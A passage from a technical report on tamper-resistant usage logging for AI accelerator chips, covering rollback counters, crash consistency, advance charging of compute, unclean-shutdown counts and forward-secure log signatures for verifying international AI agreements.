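The owner might also replace the flash with a new part whose counter is at zero. The new part lacks the key, so the accelerator rejects its replies unless the owner can make the accelerator pair with it. Manufacturers will want some way to replace failed flash, but a repair function that accepts any blank part would let the owner erase the whole history. A safer repair process would require the verifier's signature on the new pairing and would start a new session instead of restoring the old total.

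Pairing is only as secure as the weaker of the two parts, and storage makers design theirs for phones and laptops. An owner who extracted the key from a storage part in a laboratory could build an imitation that returned any count. If every pair had a different key, the owner would have to repeat this work for each accelerator.

A server's TPM can also provide rollback protection. It has counters that only go up, and it can sign a counter's value together with a nonce. The accelerator has to store the TPM's public key or a hash of it, because otherwise the owner could present a different TPM with a lower count. The owner gains nothing by raising the counter without permission, because the accelerator's saved state would then no longer match it.

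TPM and SGX counters are fast enough for an hourly log. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports that TPM counters can be incremented about 10 times a second, while *CRISP* gives about 25 milliseconds per write, which would allow 40 a second. Intel's SGX, a processor feature that runs programs in protected areas called enclaves, has offered counters on some machines. *CRISP* lists 80 to 250 milliseconds for each write to these counters, and *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured an average of 60 milliseconds.

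Wear matters more. According to both comparisons, a TPM counter lasts for 300,000 to 1.4 million writes, enough for at least 34 years of hourly updates. But a counter that advanced with every kernel, at 10 a second, could wear out in little more than eight hours. The chip should therefore group the kernels under one hash an hour, as the combined log already does. An owner could also wear out the counter on purpose with rapid writes, so only the metering firmware should have permission to increment it, and a worn-out counter shouldn't exempt the chip from rollback checks.

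O'Gara and colleagues also suggest placing ordinary flash inside a secure enclosure, with a filtered power supply so that an attacker can't disturb its writes with voltage spikes. Security then depends on the enclosure rather than the flash.

### Starting from zero each time

If a chip never loads saved state, the owner has nothing to roll back. Such a chip keeps its total and log head in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. After each power loss, the total restarts from zero under a new random session identifier, so the verifier has to keep the last record from every session.

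Petrie describes a licensing scheme as a fallback for chips without safe persistent memory. When the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, which the owner passes to the regulator. Once the regulator signs the request, the chip can run a set number of operations before it needs a new licence. Old licences don't work because each is tied to random data that the chip no longer stores.

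Petrie's off-switch design works in the same way. Each security circuit starts with no allowance and issues a new 128-bit nonce for every licence. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and two licences a day per circuit for five years. That comes to 3.65 × 10¹² licences, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁶. Petrie's own total for licences is ten times higher, which makes no practical difference.

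A usage log can use this exchange. Suppose each licence allows 86.4 units of work, a full day at top speed, and the chip must hand over its latest signed record before it gets another. The owner cuts the power after 50 units, when the last record the verifier has seen shows 20. The verifier can't tell how much work the chip did after that record, so it counts all 86.4 units as used, the most the licence allowed. A sudden power cut therefore never lowers the owner's recorded total. In a planned shutdown, the chip can sign a final total of 50 and end the session, so an honest owner's total doesn't include work the chip didn't do.

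Without licences, the random identifiers have no order, so a verifier who receives sessions A, C and D can't see that B is missing. An owner could run a secret job in a separate session and never report it. A chip with even 100 spare fuses could blow one at every start and include the number of blown fuses in its session identifier. The verifier would then see sessions 1, 3 and 4 and ask for session 2. The owner could still withhold the end of a session, which needs a separate remedy. With only 100 fuses, an honest data centre could restart each chip only once every 18 days on average.

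The scheme also depends on the random number generator. An owner who made it repeat a value could create two sessions with the same identifier and report only the one with less work. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, but notes that outsiders may struggle to check a generator's integrity. In one of his alternative circuits, the nonce is the circuit's identity followed by a licence count stored in antifuses, which avoids random numbers but again needs persistent memory.

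Licences for data centres without an outside connection can travel on a storage device or over a satellite link, and Petrie recommends that each licence last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop work immediately. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that nothing can leak out through it. This suits licences with rising serial numbers, which the chip can check against a stored count, but a nonce scheme must first send the chip's random number out of the building. A usage log needs an outward path in either case, though a few hundred bytes per chip are easy to inspect before they leave.

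In the flexHEG design Petrie and Aarne describe, every job starts a new session from zero, and the chip attaches a signed certificate to any data that leaves the job. The certificate lists, session by session, the operations that produced the data. This history survives the next power cycle because it is attached to the results. A secret job whose results never enter a declared job leaves no certificate to find.

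### Proving that the power never went off

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features in the chips, outside sensors and interviews with staff. One option in the chip layer is to keep signed certificates of the chip's work in volatile memory and prove that the power has stayed on. The paper proposes two ways to do this. With this option, a verifier might prefer one long session to many short ones.

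In one approach, the chip's system software records the time since the chip last started. If a chip reports 1,000 hours at one inspection, then 90 days later it should report 3,160 hours. A chip that has restarted in between can't report more than 2,160 hours unless the owner has made its clock run fast.

In the other approach, the verifier sends the chip an encrypted password at startup. The chip keeps the password in volatile memory and returns it at the next inspection. A power cut erases the password, and the owner has never seen it unencrypted. But the owner may have saved the encrypted message and could resend it to the restarted chip. The chip should therefore create a new decryption key at each start and keep it only in volatile memory too, so that it can't decrypt the old message.

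Both methods detect a restart but can't recover the data the chip lost. The lost certificates may have described secret work, or an ordinary power failure may have caused the restart. Restarts will be common across 100,000 chips over five years. If each chip restarted once a month, the verifier would have to collect final records from 6 million sessions. At 200 bytes each, the records would take up only 1.2 gigabytes, but the verifier could hardly investigate every restart. Continuous power is more useful over short periods, such as the weeks between two collections.

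Baker and colleagues also suggest storing a count of certificates in fuses or other memory whose value can only increase. The count includes certificates that the chip has started but not finished, so an owner can't drop one by interrupting it. The chip signs the count together with the verifier's nonce, and the verifier compares the count with the number of certificates the owner has handed over.

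### Counters on other machines

Other computers can store a chip's latest count. TrInc, an early system of this kind, gives a computer a small trusted component with a counter, and *T-Lease* (2021) describes its purpose as preventing equivocation (telling different things to different parties). The component attaches a counter value to each message and never uses the same value twice, so a machine can't produce two equally valid versions of record 505. But the counter has to keep its value through a power cut, and an AI chip without persistent memory would have to use a counter on another machine.

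*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) protects programs in SGX enclaves from rollback without persistent counters by having a group of machines store one another's counts. An AI chip could protect its usage log in the same way. After adding each record, it would send its latest count to the other machines and continue once enough of them had confirmed. After a restart, it would collect their stored counts, take the highest, and reject any saved state with a lower count. The chip would authenticate the counts it sends, so a dishonest machine could return an old count but couldn't invent a new one.

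The number of helpers follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are *n* helpers, of which *u* may be out of reach and *f* may be dishonest, and the chip waits for *q* answers each time. It can't wait for more than the reachable ones, so *q* is at most *n* − *u*. The helpers that confirmed the latest count and the helpers that answer after a restart overlap in at least 2*q* − *n* machines. At least one of these has to be honest, so 2*q* − *n* must be at least *f* + 1. Together, these conditions give

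*n* ≥ 2*u* + *f* + 1

To tolerate one unreachable helper and one dishonest helper, the chip needs four helpers and answers from three of them. A helper loses its counts when it restarts, so it must be treated as unreachable until it has caught up.

Updates are fast because they use only memory. *CRISP* lists 1 to 3 milliseconds for a write with four ROTE servers, and no limit on the number of writes. Matetic's slides for *ROTE* (2017) give an overhead of 1 to 2 milliseconds on a low-latency network. *CRISP* also says that the complexity of such services hinders their adoption.

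Matetic and colleagues claim that an attacker can break ROTE's protection only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. This is a strong guarantee for a cloud customer whose helper machines belong to different parties, but the owner of an AI data centre may hold every helper, and can reset them all by cutting power to the building. *Trust Management as a Service* also considers ROTE less robust against rollback than hardware counters.

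Most of the helpers therefore have to be outside the owner's control. In the example with four, the owner could control only one, and the others might belong to the verifier, a treaty partner and a neutral organisation. Distance hardly matters, because the log changes once an hour and a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. If the chip can't reach three helpers after a restart, it can leave the old total unchanged and begin a new session from zero.

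Nimble (2023) brought rollback protection to confidential cloud services. Small trusted programs on several machines hold the latest head of a ledger, while ordinary cloud storage holds the ledger itself. This resembles keeping a chip's log on the owner's disks and its heads elsewhere. Cloud customers sometimes want to return to an earlier state deliberately, and *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) is about making such rollbacks secure and auditable. An honest chip owner has no reason to erase records of work the chip has done, so the chip can refuse every rollback without inconveniencing them.

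### Choosing where to keep the count

For chips already in use, the most realistic choice is probably random sessions, with the verifier keeping the history and any spare fuses used to number restarts. A new chip could include thousands of antifuses or come with a paired flash part inside its enclosure, and would then need less regular contact with the verifier. The fuse rows in the table assume that the chip also blows a fuse at each start.

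| Option | Step | Lifetime | What the verifier has to trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 spare fuses | 18 days | Five years without restarts | The chip and its programming voltage | Each restart can hide up to 18 days |
| 1,825 fuses | One day | Five years without restarts | The same | Each restart can hide up to a day |
| 43,800 fuses | One hour | Five years without restarts | The same | Each restart can hide up to an hour |
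| Paired flash counter | One record | Billions of counts in principle, fewer if the memory wears out | The chip, the flash part and the factory that paired them | The owner extracts the key or pairs a blank part |
| TPM counter | One record | At least 34 years at one write an hour | The chip, the TPM and the link between them | The counter wears out, or the owner substitutes another TPM |
| Random sessions | One power session | No wear | The chip's random numbers and the verifier's own records | The owner withholds a session or the end of one |
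| Other machines | One record | No wear | Enough helpers outside the owner's control | The owner resets or controls too many helpers |

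## Power cuts and crash consistency

An hourly counter limits how much work can go missing from the log after a restart, but an hour is still a lot of work. Suppose a chip runs at top speed and updates its saved total only at the end of each hour. If the power fails at minute 59, the chip has done 3.54 × 10¹⁸ operations since its last save. When it restarts, it continues from the previous hour's total, so the log is missing 98% of an hour's capacity.

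Power failures happen by accident, but an owner can also cause one at any time. If the chip writes a log record every hour and takes five minutes to restart, an owner who always cuts the power at minute 59 can compute for 59 of every 64 minutes without the log ever gaining a record. To keep its progress, the training software only has to save the model's weights to disk just before each cut.

A system is crash-consistent if a sudden stop at any moment leaves its stored data in a usable state. The University of Washington's *Lecture* on crash recovery lists the usual assumptions that a machine can stop at any point and that writes may reach the disk out of order. Hardware often writes a single disk sector either completely or not at all, and a 200-byte record fits in one sector, so half-written records are a minor concern. A power failure between the several steps of adding a record is a larger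 problem.

### Six ways to order three steps

At the end of an hour, the chip has to sign record 505, write it to the owner's disk and advance its protected counter from 504 to 505. The chip starts only from a saved state whose number matches the counter. If the chip signs after writing, it adds the signature to the record already on the disk.

| Order | Power fails after one step | Power fails after two steps |
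|---|---|---|
| Sign, write, advance | Record lost, chip restarts from 504 | Valid record 505, counter still at 504 |
| Write, sign, advance | Record unsigned, chip restarts from 504 | Valid record 505, counter still at 504 |
| Sign, advance, write | Record lost, chip restarts from 504 | Counter at 505 with no record, chip can't start |
| Write, advance, sign | Record unsigned, chip restarts from 504 | Counter at 505, record unsigned, chip can't start |
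| Advance, sign, write | Counter at 505 with no record, chip can't start | Counter at 505 with no record, chip can't start |
| Advance, write, sign | Counter at 505 with no record, chip can't start | Counter at 505, record unsigned, chip can't start |

Four of the six orders can leave a chip permanently unable to start, because its counter is ahead of every available saved state. If 100,000 chips update at different times and each is vulnerable for a tenth of a second an hour, a site-wide power failure would disable about three.

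The two orders that advance the counter last avoid this, as long as the disk keeps state 504 until the counter has advanced. But they let the owner choose between two histories. Suppose record 505 shows 3.6 units. The owner cuts the power just before the counter advances, restarts the chip from state 504, leaves it almost idle for an hour and receives another record 505 showing 0.1 units. Both records have valid signatures, and the owner destroys the one showing 3.6.

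If the startup rule let the chip accept a state one step behind its counter, an honest power failure would no longer disable the chip, but the owner could discard the newest record at every restart. The chip also can't confirm that a record has reached the disk, because the owner controls the disk. Even an honest server can lose a record in a power cut if it reports the write as finished while the data is still in temporary memory, although the chip did everything in the right order.

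### Finishing an interrupted update

Security researchers have studied the same problem for protected programs, such as those in SGX enclaves, which also keep their saved state on an untrusted disk. *Ariadne*, by Strackx and Piessens, requires that after a power loss a program either recovers its last stored state or stops because it detects tampering. A chip that stops after a power failure when nobody has tampered with anything does not meet this requirement.

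Databases often solve the problem with a two-phase commit, in which every party prepares a change before any of them makes it final. Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, worked out a version for protected programs. Applied to the usage log, it would work as follows:

1. The chip signs a provisional record 505 and gives it to the host.
2. The host writes the record to disk and asks the chip to commit.
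3. The chip checks the provisional record and stores its hash in protected memory, which makes it final.

If the power fails before step 3, the old state still matches the protected memory. If it fails after step 3, the new state matches and is already on the disk, so the chip can always start. However, the owner sees the provisional record before deciding whether to commit it.

Parno and colleagues rejected the method partly for this reason. Their example is a program that limits password guesses. An attacker who can tell from the program's timing that a guess was wrong can abandon the request before the program counts the guess. A chip owner could keep a busy hour out of the log in the same way.

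Memoir instead changes the protected memory before it carries out a request. The computer first saves the program's current state and the request to disk. The program then replaces the hash in its protected memory:

new summary = H(old summary ‖ request)

The program stores a summary of its saved state and the next request before it carries out the request. After a crash, the computer presents the saved state and the request again. The program checks that the two together produce the stored summary, then repeats that exact request and refuses any other. The program must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so that an attacker learns nothing new from the repetition.

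On a desktop PC, this protection added 76 milliseconds to each request, 43 for writing to the disk and 33 for the protected memory. That delay would hardly matter for a log written once an hour. Parno and colleagues also wrote a 5,816-step machine-checked proof that the protocols keep the program's state continuous. The proof seems justified, since Jangid, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, describe this kind of protection as hard to implement and validate.

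A usage log can follow Memoir's order of steps, but it cannot recover by replaying work as Memoir does. Repeating an hour of GPU work would not undo the first hour, and the owner would already have the results. The chip therefore has to change its protected memory before the owner gets any computing.

### Charging in advance

In practice, the chip adds a block of work to its total before doing it. Daily licences have the same effect, but a chip can also do this alone, with a protected counter in which each step stands for one block:

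1. Before starting work, the chip advances the counter by one, which charges 3.6 units, and waits for the memory to confirm the change.
2. The chip works until it has done 3.6 units, then charges another block before continuing.
3. At a planned shutdown, the chip stops work and signs a final record that lists the unused part of the block as a refund.
4. At every start, the chip charges a new block.

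If the counter shows 420 blocks and the final records list 3.8 units of refunds, the verifier calculates 420 × 3.6 − 3.8 = 1,508.2 units. While the chip is running, the charged total is always at least as high as the work done. A power cut at minute 59 leaves a charge of 3.6 units for 3.54 units of work, and a cut one second after the start leaves the same charge for almost no work. Each cut can therefore make the total too high by up to one block, but never too low.

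This method also prevents the cases in the table where a chip is disabled, because the chip can read the charged total from the counter without a matching record. If record 505 is missing, the log contains a charged block with no details, and the verifier counts it in full. Some signature schemes reserve their numbered keys in advance for a similar reason.

Smaller blocks reduce the overcharge but wear out the memory sooner. The table assumes that a chip runs at top speed for five years and has one unplanned power cut a year, at a random point in a block. It also assumes that the memory lasts for 100,000 writes, which is what Parno and colleagues expected of a TPM's protected memory.

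| Block at top speed | Writes in five years | Memory lasts | Largest overcharge per cut | Average overcharge from five cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 43,800 | 11 years | 3.6 units | 9 units |
| Ten minutes | 262,800 | 1.9 years | 0.6 units | 1.5 units |
| One minute | 2,628,000 | 69 days | 0.06 units | 0.15 units |

Hourly blocks look like the best choice. They overcount by 9 units on average, which is less than 0.01% of what the chip could do in five years. Across 100,000 chips, the overcount is 9 × 10²³ operations, about a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for one model. If each chip lost power once a month, the overcount would be 12 times as large and would pass the threshold, so an honest owner might ask for ten-minute blocks. Ten-minute blocks need a more durable counter, such as the best TPM counters, which can last for 1.4 million writes. One-minute blocks would wear out even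 those in less than three years, unless the chip alternated between two or more of them.

### Saving on stored charge

The chip could avoid most of the wear by keeping its exact total in volatile memory and saving it only when the power fails. In *ICE*, Strackx, Jacobs and Piessens (2014) designed a scheme for Intel's SGX that doesn't depend on secure non-volatile storage for every update. Parno and colleagues suggest giving the TPM a small volatile cache and a capacitor that would store enough charge to copy the cache into permanent memory when the power goes out.

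A rough calculation suggests that this capacitor would be far too large to fit inside the chip, so it would sit on the circuit board, where the owner can reach it. The slowest TPM that Parno and colleagues tested took 82 milliseconds to write to its protected memory. If the circuit draws 0.1 watts during the write, it needs about 8 millijoules. To supply this while its voltage falls from 3.3 to 2.5 volts, the capacitor would need a capacitance of about 3.5 millifarads.

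If the owner removes the capacitor and cuts the power, the chip doesn't save its current state. The protected memory still holds the value from the last successful save, so an old copy of the state matches it and the log loses its record of all the work since then.

Parno and colleagues addressed a similar attack in a faster version of Memoir, which keeps recent history in one of the TPM's PCRs. This version relies on an uninterruptible power supply, a battery unit that warns the computer of a power failure in time to save the register's contents. An attacker can unplug the battery unit, so the program sets a guard bit in permanent memory when it first uses the register, and the emergency save clears the bit. If the program starts with an empty register and the bit still set, the save never happened, and the program refuses to continue.

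An attacker could still get past the guard bit by restarting the computer and extending the empty register with the first few requests from the previous session. The register would then match an old state without being empty. To prevent this, the program mixes a secret into every extension, so nobody else can reproduce the register's value. This version writes to permanent memory only twice per start, and Parno and colleagues conservatively estimate that the memory would last more than 136 years.

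Capacitors can fail without tampering, so refusing to start is a harsh response for an AI chip. A milder option is for the chip to log each hour of use in advance, as before, and use the capacitor only to save a correction for any unused time when the power is cut. If the save succeeds, the total is exact. If someone has removed the capacitor, the chip can't save the correction and the full hour stays in the log, so the owner gains nothing by removing it.

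The chip must stop all work before it begins the emergency save, and charge a new block before it resumes. Otherwise the owner could briefly lower the voltage one minute into a 60-minute block, get the other 59 minutes credited back, and keep computing.

### When a crash is the excuse

Even if the totals are protected, a power cut can destroy some of the details. An hour's list of kernels might take up 36 megabytes, and part of it may still be in the server's memory when the power fails. If a verifier accepts that honest crashes lose entries, they must allow some gaps at the end of a log, and a dishonest owner can arrange for the incriminating entries to be among those lost.

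*Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) describes a crash attack, in which an intruder takes over a machine, deletes the log entries that reveal the break-in and then crashes the machine. With earlier forward-secure logs, the result looked the same as the aftermath of a power failure.

The more entries a normal crash can destroy, the more missing entries a verifier has to excuse. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) defines *cs* as the largest number of entries that a normal crash can lose. If the last entry in a crashed log is number n, entries n − cs + 1 to n + cs are "expendable", so the verifier can't treat their absence as evidence of tampering. The paper's Windows PC could handle 500 events a second and might hold them in temporary memory for 30 seconds, so cs was 15,000. The verifier would have to accept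 gaps in a range of 30,000 entries.

Blass and Noubir's log, SLiC, hides the order of its entries so that a verifier can tell a crash from tampering. It encrypts each new entry and stores it at a pseudo-random position, moving the entry already there to the end of the file. An intruder who cuts off the end of the file therefore deletes a random selection of old and new entries. The verifier, who knows the starting secret, recomputes all the positions and checks whether only the newest entries are missing, as they would be after a real crash.

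For example, suppose a file has 1,000 entries, the verifier tolerates the loss of the newest 20, and an intruder deletes the entries in the last ten positions in the file. The intruder avoids detection only if all ten happened to be among the newest 20, which has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹.

This protection assumes that the intruder sees the file only once. Avizheh and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker, who can read the file after every new entry. Such an attacker can save a copy, restore it later, delete the current keys and blame a crash. The old copy passes SLiC's checks because it was valid when it was saved. The owner of an AI chip has this ability from the first day because the log is on the owner's disk.

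Avizheh and colleagues define crash integrity through a game in which an attacker chooses events, watches the log grow, then takes over the machine, alters anything on it and crashes it. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts a log with a changed entry, a log missing a non-expendable entry, or an earlier version of the whole log. A scheme has crash integrity if every efficient attacker's chance of winning stays below a stated bound. Avizheh and colleagues show that no scheme can achieve this if the verifier has only the starting secret and can't rely on any information the machine kept about its latest state.

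Their solution therefore gives the machine a small protected memory, which the attacker can read and change only after taking over the machine. It holds two keys. One changes with every entry, as in an ordinary forward-secure log. The other changes at random moments, with probability 1/m at each entry. After a crash, the verifier recomputes the whole sequence of keys and checks whether the second key fits the length of the log. If the attacker has removed too many entries, the key will probably be too recent. An attacker who removes ℓ entries more than a normal crash could lose, and leaves the second key alone, succeeds with a probability of at most

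(1 − 1/m)^ℓ × 1 / (⌊cs/m⌋ + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the tests, m and cs were both about 16,000. The formula gives an attacker a 1% chance of removing about 64,000 entries beyond the forgiven ones. At 500 events a second, this is a little over two minutes of activity.

With a smaller m, the verifier could detect shorter deletions, but the key would change more often, so an honest machine would be more likely to crash in the middle of a key change. The verifier might then find no key. Avizheh and colleagues suggest using several keys that change at different rates, so that at least one probably survives.

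In their tests, writing about a million short entries took 2 seconds without protection, 40 seconds with their two keys and 95 seconds with SLiC. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, their scheme wrote about 3,200 entries a second, far more than the ten kernel entries a second in the earlier estimate. SLiC also makes the log slow to search, because a reader has to reverse the encryption and the shuffling first.

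*Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) later added a coding scheme that helps recover entries after a crash. This could help an honest owner restore a damaged kernel list. But any such code can repair only limited damage, and a dishonest owner can always delete more than that.

A chip that can update its protected memory every hour can store the log head there, so it doesn't need randomly changing keys for its hourly records. Its remaining weakness is that the owner can destroy the detail of the hour in progress by cutting the power.

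### Counting unclean shutdowns

A shutdown is unclean if it happens before the chip can sign a final record. The chip can't record an unclean shutdown as it happens, but if it counts its starts in protected memory, the verifier can later work out how many there were. If a chip has started 66 times, the owner hands over 60 final records, and one session is still running, then five sessions must have ended uncleanly. An owner who hides a genuine final record only raises this number and loses a refund. Final records from emergency saves should carry a label, because those power cuts may also have destroyed details.

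The verifier can use this count to correct the totals from a chip that records work after doing it. If the chip reliably saves its total every hour, each unclean shutdown can hide at most one hour of work. Adding 3.6 units per unclean shutdown therefore gives the same protection as recording work in advance.

The count can also show whether an owner is causing the cuts. Suppose that chips with honest owners average one unclean shutdown a year and that these failures are independent. Inspecting every chip that reaches 15 unclean shutdowns within five years would then mean visiting about 23 of every 100,000 chips with honest owners.

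Hiding a large training run this way takes far more cuts than that. At 3.54 units per cut, an owner who charges afterwards needs about 2.8 million unclean shutdowns to conceal 10²⁵ operations, or 29 on each of 100,000 chips. If those shutdowns all happened within a year, the verifier would see 2.8 million cuts on top of the expected 100,000. An owner who doubled the normal rate would hide at most 3.5 × 10²³ operations, 3.5% of the threshold. The verifier could therefore detect a large run even if its estimate of the normal rate were quite inaccurate.

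Failures aren't independent, because one fault in a building's power supply can stop thousands of chips at once. In a bad year, a site might have several times its expected number of failures without any cheating. The verifier should look at which chips stopped together. A genuine supply fault stops every chip on the same circuit, whatever it was working on. If the chips in one training job keep losing power while others on the same circuit stay on, an inspector has good reason to visit. The owner could cut the whole circuit to make the fault look genuine, but that would also interrupt the legitimate work on it.

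## Signing keys that change over time and are erased

The counters, advance charges and final records all depend on a signature that the owner can't produce. But if the chip signs everything with one key, an owner who extracts that key in a laboratory after three years can forge records for all three years.

A signing scheme is forward-secure if someone who steals the current key can't use it to forge records from earlier periods. The chip signs with a different key in each period, called an epoch, and erases the key when the epoch ends. In the formal definition, an attacker chooses messages and sees the chip's signatures on them over successive epochs, then breaks in and obtains the current key. The scheme is forward-secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of then producing a valid signature for an earlier epoch on a message the chip didn't sign in that epoch.

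### Hashing a key forward

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee worked out this idea for logs in 1997. A year later, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, used it in a complete logging system. The logging machine and a server that the verifier trusts start with the same secret key, K₁. After using a key, the machine replaces it:

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

A thief who has K₃ can compute K₄ and every later key, but not K₂. The machine has to erase each key as soon as it has computed the next, because a thief who found a surviving copy could forge log entries for that key's epoch and all later ones.

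Suppose a chip writes one record an hour and changes its key every 730 records, or about once a month. A thief reads the key just after record 1,900.

| Epoch | Records | Key | What the thief can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–730 | K₁, erased | Nothing |
| 2 | 731–1,460 | K₂ = H(K₁), erased | Nothing |
| 3 | 1,461–2,190 | K₃ = H(K₂), stolen | All 730 records, including the 440 already written |
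| 4 onwards | 2,191 onwards | K₄ = H(K₃), and so on | Everything |

*Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, by Dörre and Ottenhues, points out that records from the epoch in which a key is stolen can never be trusted, because the thief holds the key for the whole epoch. Shorter epochs reduce the loss. Schneier and Kelsey's machine and syslog-ng's *secure logging* module for servers both change the key after every record. A thief can then tamper with at most one old record, and only by stealing the key after that record is written but before the key changes.

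Schneier and Kelsey also derive an encryption key for each record from the same secret and the record's type, so the server can let an inspector read only some types of record. In a chip log, a regulator could see the hourly totals while the kernel lists stayed encrypted until an incident. But the server can compute every key, so the owner would have to trust whoever runs it with those lists.

### Why a shared key needs a trusted server

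Anyone who holds K₁ can check the whole log but can also forge all of it, so only the server can safely hold it. An inspector who copies the log on site can recompute the hash chain without the server's help, but must send the last hash and its MAC to the server, which derives the right key and replies with whether the MAC is valid.

The server doesn't need a permanent connection to the logging machine. At the start, the machine encrypts its first key so that only the server can read it, and Schneier and Kelsey suggest that a courier could carry the encrypted key on a diskette. That would suit a data centre with no outside network connection.

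Checking only the last MAC can let a forgery go unnoticed for a time, a problem that Ma and Tsudik call delayed detection in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. Suppose the server has received the first 20,000 records and a thief steals the key at record 30,000. The thief changes some of the records from 20,001 to 29,999 and recomputes the hash chain, but can't produce new MACs for them and leaves the old ones in place. From record 30,000 onwards, the thief computes valid MACs with the stolen key. If an inspector copies the log at record 30,500 and asks the server to check the last MAC, it is valid. The server detects the forgery only when it receives the full log and checks every MAC.

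For the same reason, if the owner may have stolen the latest key, the inspector has to check a signature from each epoch of the chip log, not just the latest one.

Ma and Tsudik also propose a way for inspectors to check a log without asking the server. The machine computes two MACs over the log, starting from different keys, and the inspectors hold only one of the keys. An inspector could forge a log that satisfied other inspectors, but the server could detect the forgery by checking the other MAC. The server can still forge any log, so if one treaty partner ran it, the other could dismiss evidence of a real violation as forged.

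The journald program, which many Linux distributions install by default, can seal its logs with a key that changes at fixed intervals (epochs), for example every 15 minutes. Dörre and Ottenhues found a flaw that let an intruder forge arbitrary entries for any past time without the checking tool noticing. Two other flaws let an intruder hide entries by cutting off the log or by exploiting how the tool filters what it displays. The researchers blame the way journald combined its cryptographic parts, because the theory behind those parts was sound. In their corrected design, the verifier also checks that the seals are numbered without gaps, that every epoch has a closing seal and that each entry's time falls within its epoch. A chip log with epochs would need all of these checks.

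### Signatures that anyone can check

In 1999, Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner published a signature scheme in which the private key changes over time while the public key stays the same. The private key is a set of numbers. At the end of each epoch, the signer replaces each number with the remainder left when its square is divided by N, the product of two secret primes.

In a toy version, N is 77 and the first key is 5. Squaring 5 gives 25, the key for epoch 2. Squaring 25 gives 625, which leaves 9 after division by 77, so the key for epoch 3 is 9. Squaring 9 gives 81, which leaves 4, the public key. A thief who steals the epoch 3 key can easily compute the public key, but to recover the epoch 2 key, the thief must find a number whose square leaves 9. With N this small, anyone can find 25 by trial, but when N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to recover the earlier key without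 N's prime factors. The signer must therefore discard those factors as soon as the keys exist.

Keys in the Bellare–Miner signature scheme are large. *A New Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (Abdalla and Reyzin, 2000) introduced a scheme with much shorter keys. In the versions later adapted for logs, a Bellare–Miner private key takes up 20,480 bytes and an Abdalla–Reyzin private key takes up 384.

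*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) is designed specifically for logs, and lets an inspector check a log without being able to write to it. In outline, the machine creates a batch of ordinary key pairs in advance, signs the list of public keys, and erases each private key after using it. The inspector needs only the first public key to start checking.

Signatures on every entry take up space, so Ma and Tsudik combine them into one that covers the entire log. The machine merges each new signature into the combined one and erases the individual signature. If someone changes or removes any entry, the check fails. An attacker who breaks in later must either keep the old combined signature or start a new one, and so can't cut off the newest records without detection.

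With a combined signature, losing one entry to a bad disk makes the whole signature fail, and the verifier can't tell which entry caused it. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* (Hartung, 2019) adds redundancy to the combined signature, so that a verifier can still identify and check the intact entries as long as the number of damaged ones stays below a set limit.

Two further schemes reduce computation, the first for signers and the second for verifiers. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) describes BAF, which is designed for small devices and needs only a few hashes to sign an entry. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) describes LogFAS, in which the verifier's heaviest calculations don't increase with the length of the log.

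The second paper timed the main schemes on a 3-gigahertz Xeon processor. The table combines those timings with sizes calculated from the paper's parameters, which give 80-bit security, less than current standards require. The sizes in the shared-key row instead follow Ma and Tsudik, who assume 256-bit hashes and MACs. FssAgg is Ma and Tsudik's name for combined signatures. The initials after it identify the underlying scheme: BLS is based on elliptic curves, BM is Bellare and Miner's, and AR is Abdalla and Reyzin's.

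| Scheme | Sign one entry | Check 10,000 entries | Signature data | Key storage on the logger | Verifier's keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | 0.004 ms | 0.02 s | 64 bytes per entry | 32 bytes | 32 bytes, secret |
| Logcrypt | 2.05 ms | 140 s | 40 bytes per entry | 84 bytes per future entry | 104 bytes to start |
| FssAgg-BLS | 1.8 ms | 260 s | 64 bytes in all | 20 bytes | 20 bytes per entry |
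| FssAgg-BM | 13.1 ms | 47 s | 128 bytes in all | 20,480 bytes | 20,480 bytes |
| FssAgg-AR | 28 ms | 190 s | 128 bytes in all | 384 bytes | 384 bytes |
| BAF | 0.007 ms | 20 s | 20 bytes in all | 60 bytes | 128 bytes per entry |
| LogFAS | 1.2 ms | 0.1 s | 456 bytes per entry | About 1,500 bytes per future entry | 1,224 bytes for all loggers |

Any of these schemes is fast enough to sign one record an hour, so storage matters more. LogFAS would need about 66 megabytes of keys and related data for 43,800 records. That is far too much for a root of trust to store, and much of it must stay secret until it is used. With BAF, the chip stores only 60 bytes, but the verifier needs 5.6 megabytes of public keys for each chip, or 560 gigabytes for 100,000 chips.

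Some of the schemes are also insecure. *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* (Hartung, 2017) describes two attacks on LogFAS and one each on the BM and AR versions of FssAgg. The attacks allow nearly arbitrary forgeries, in some cases by recovering the secret key. All three schemes had security proofs, and Hartung identifies the errors in them.

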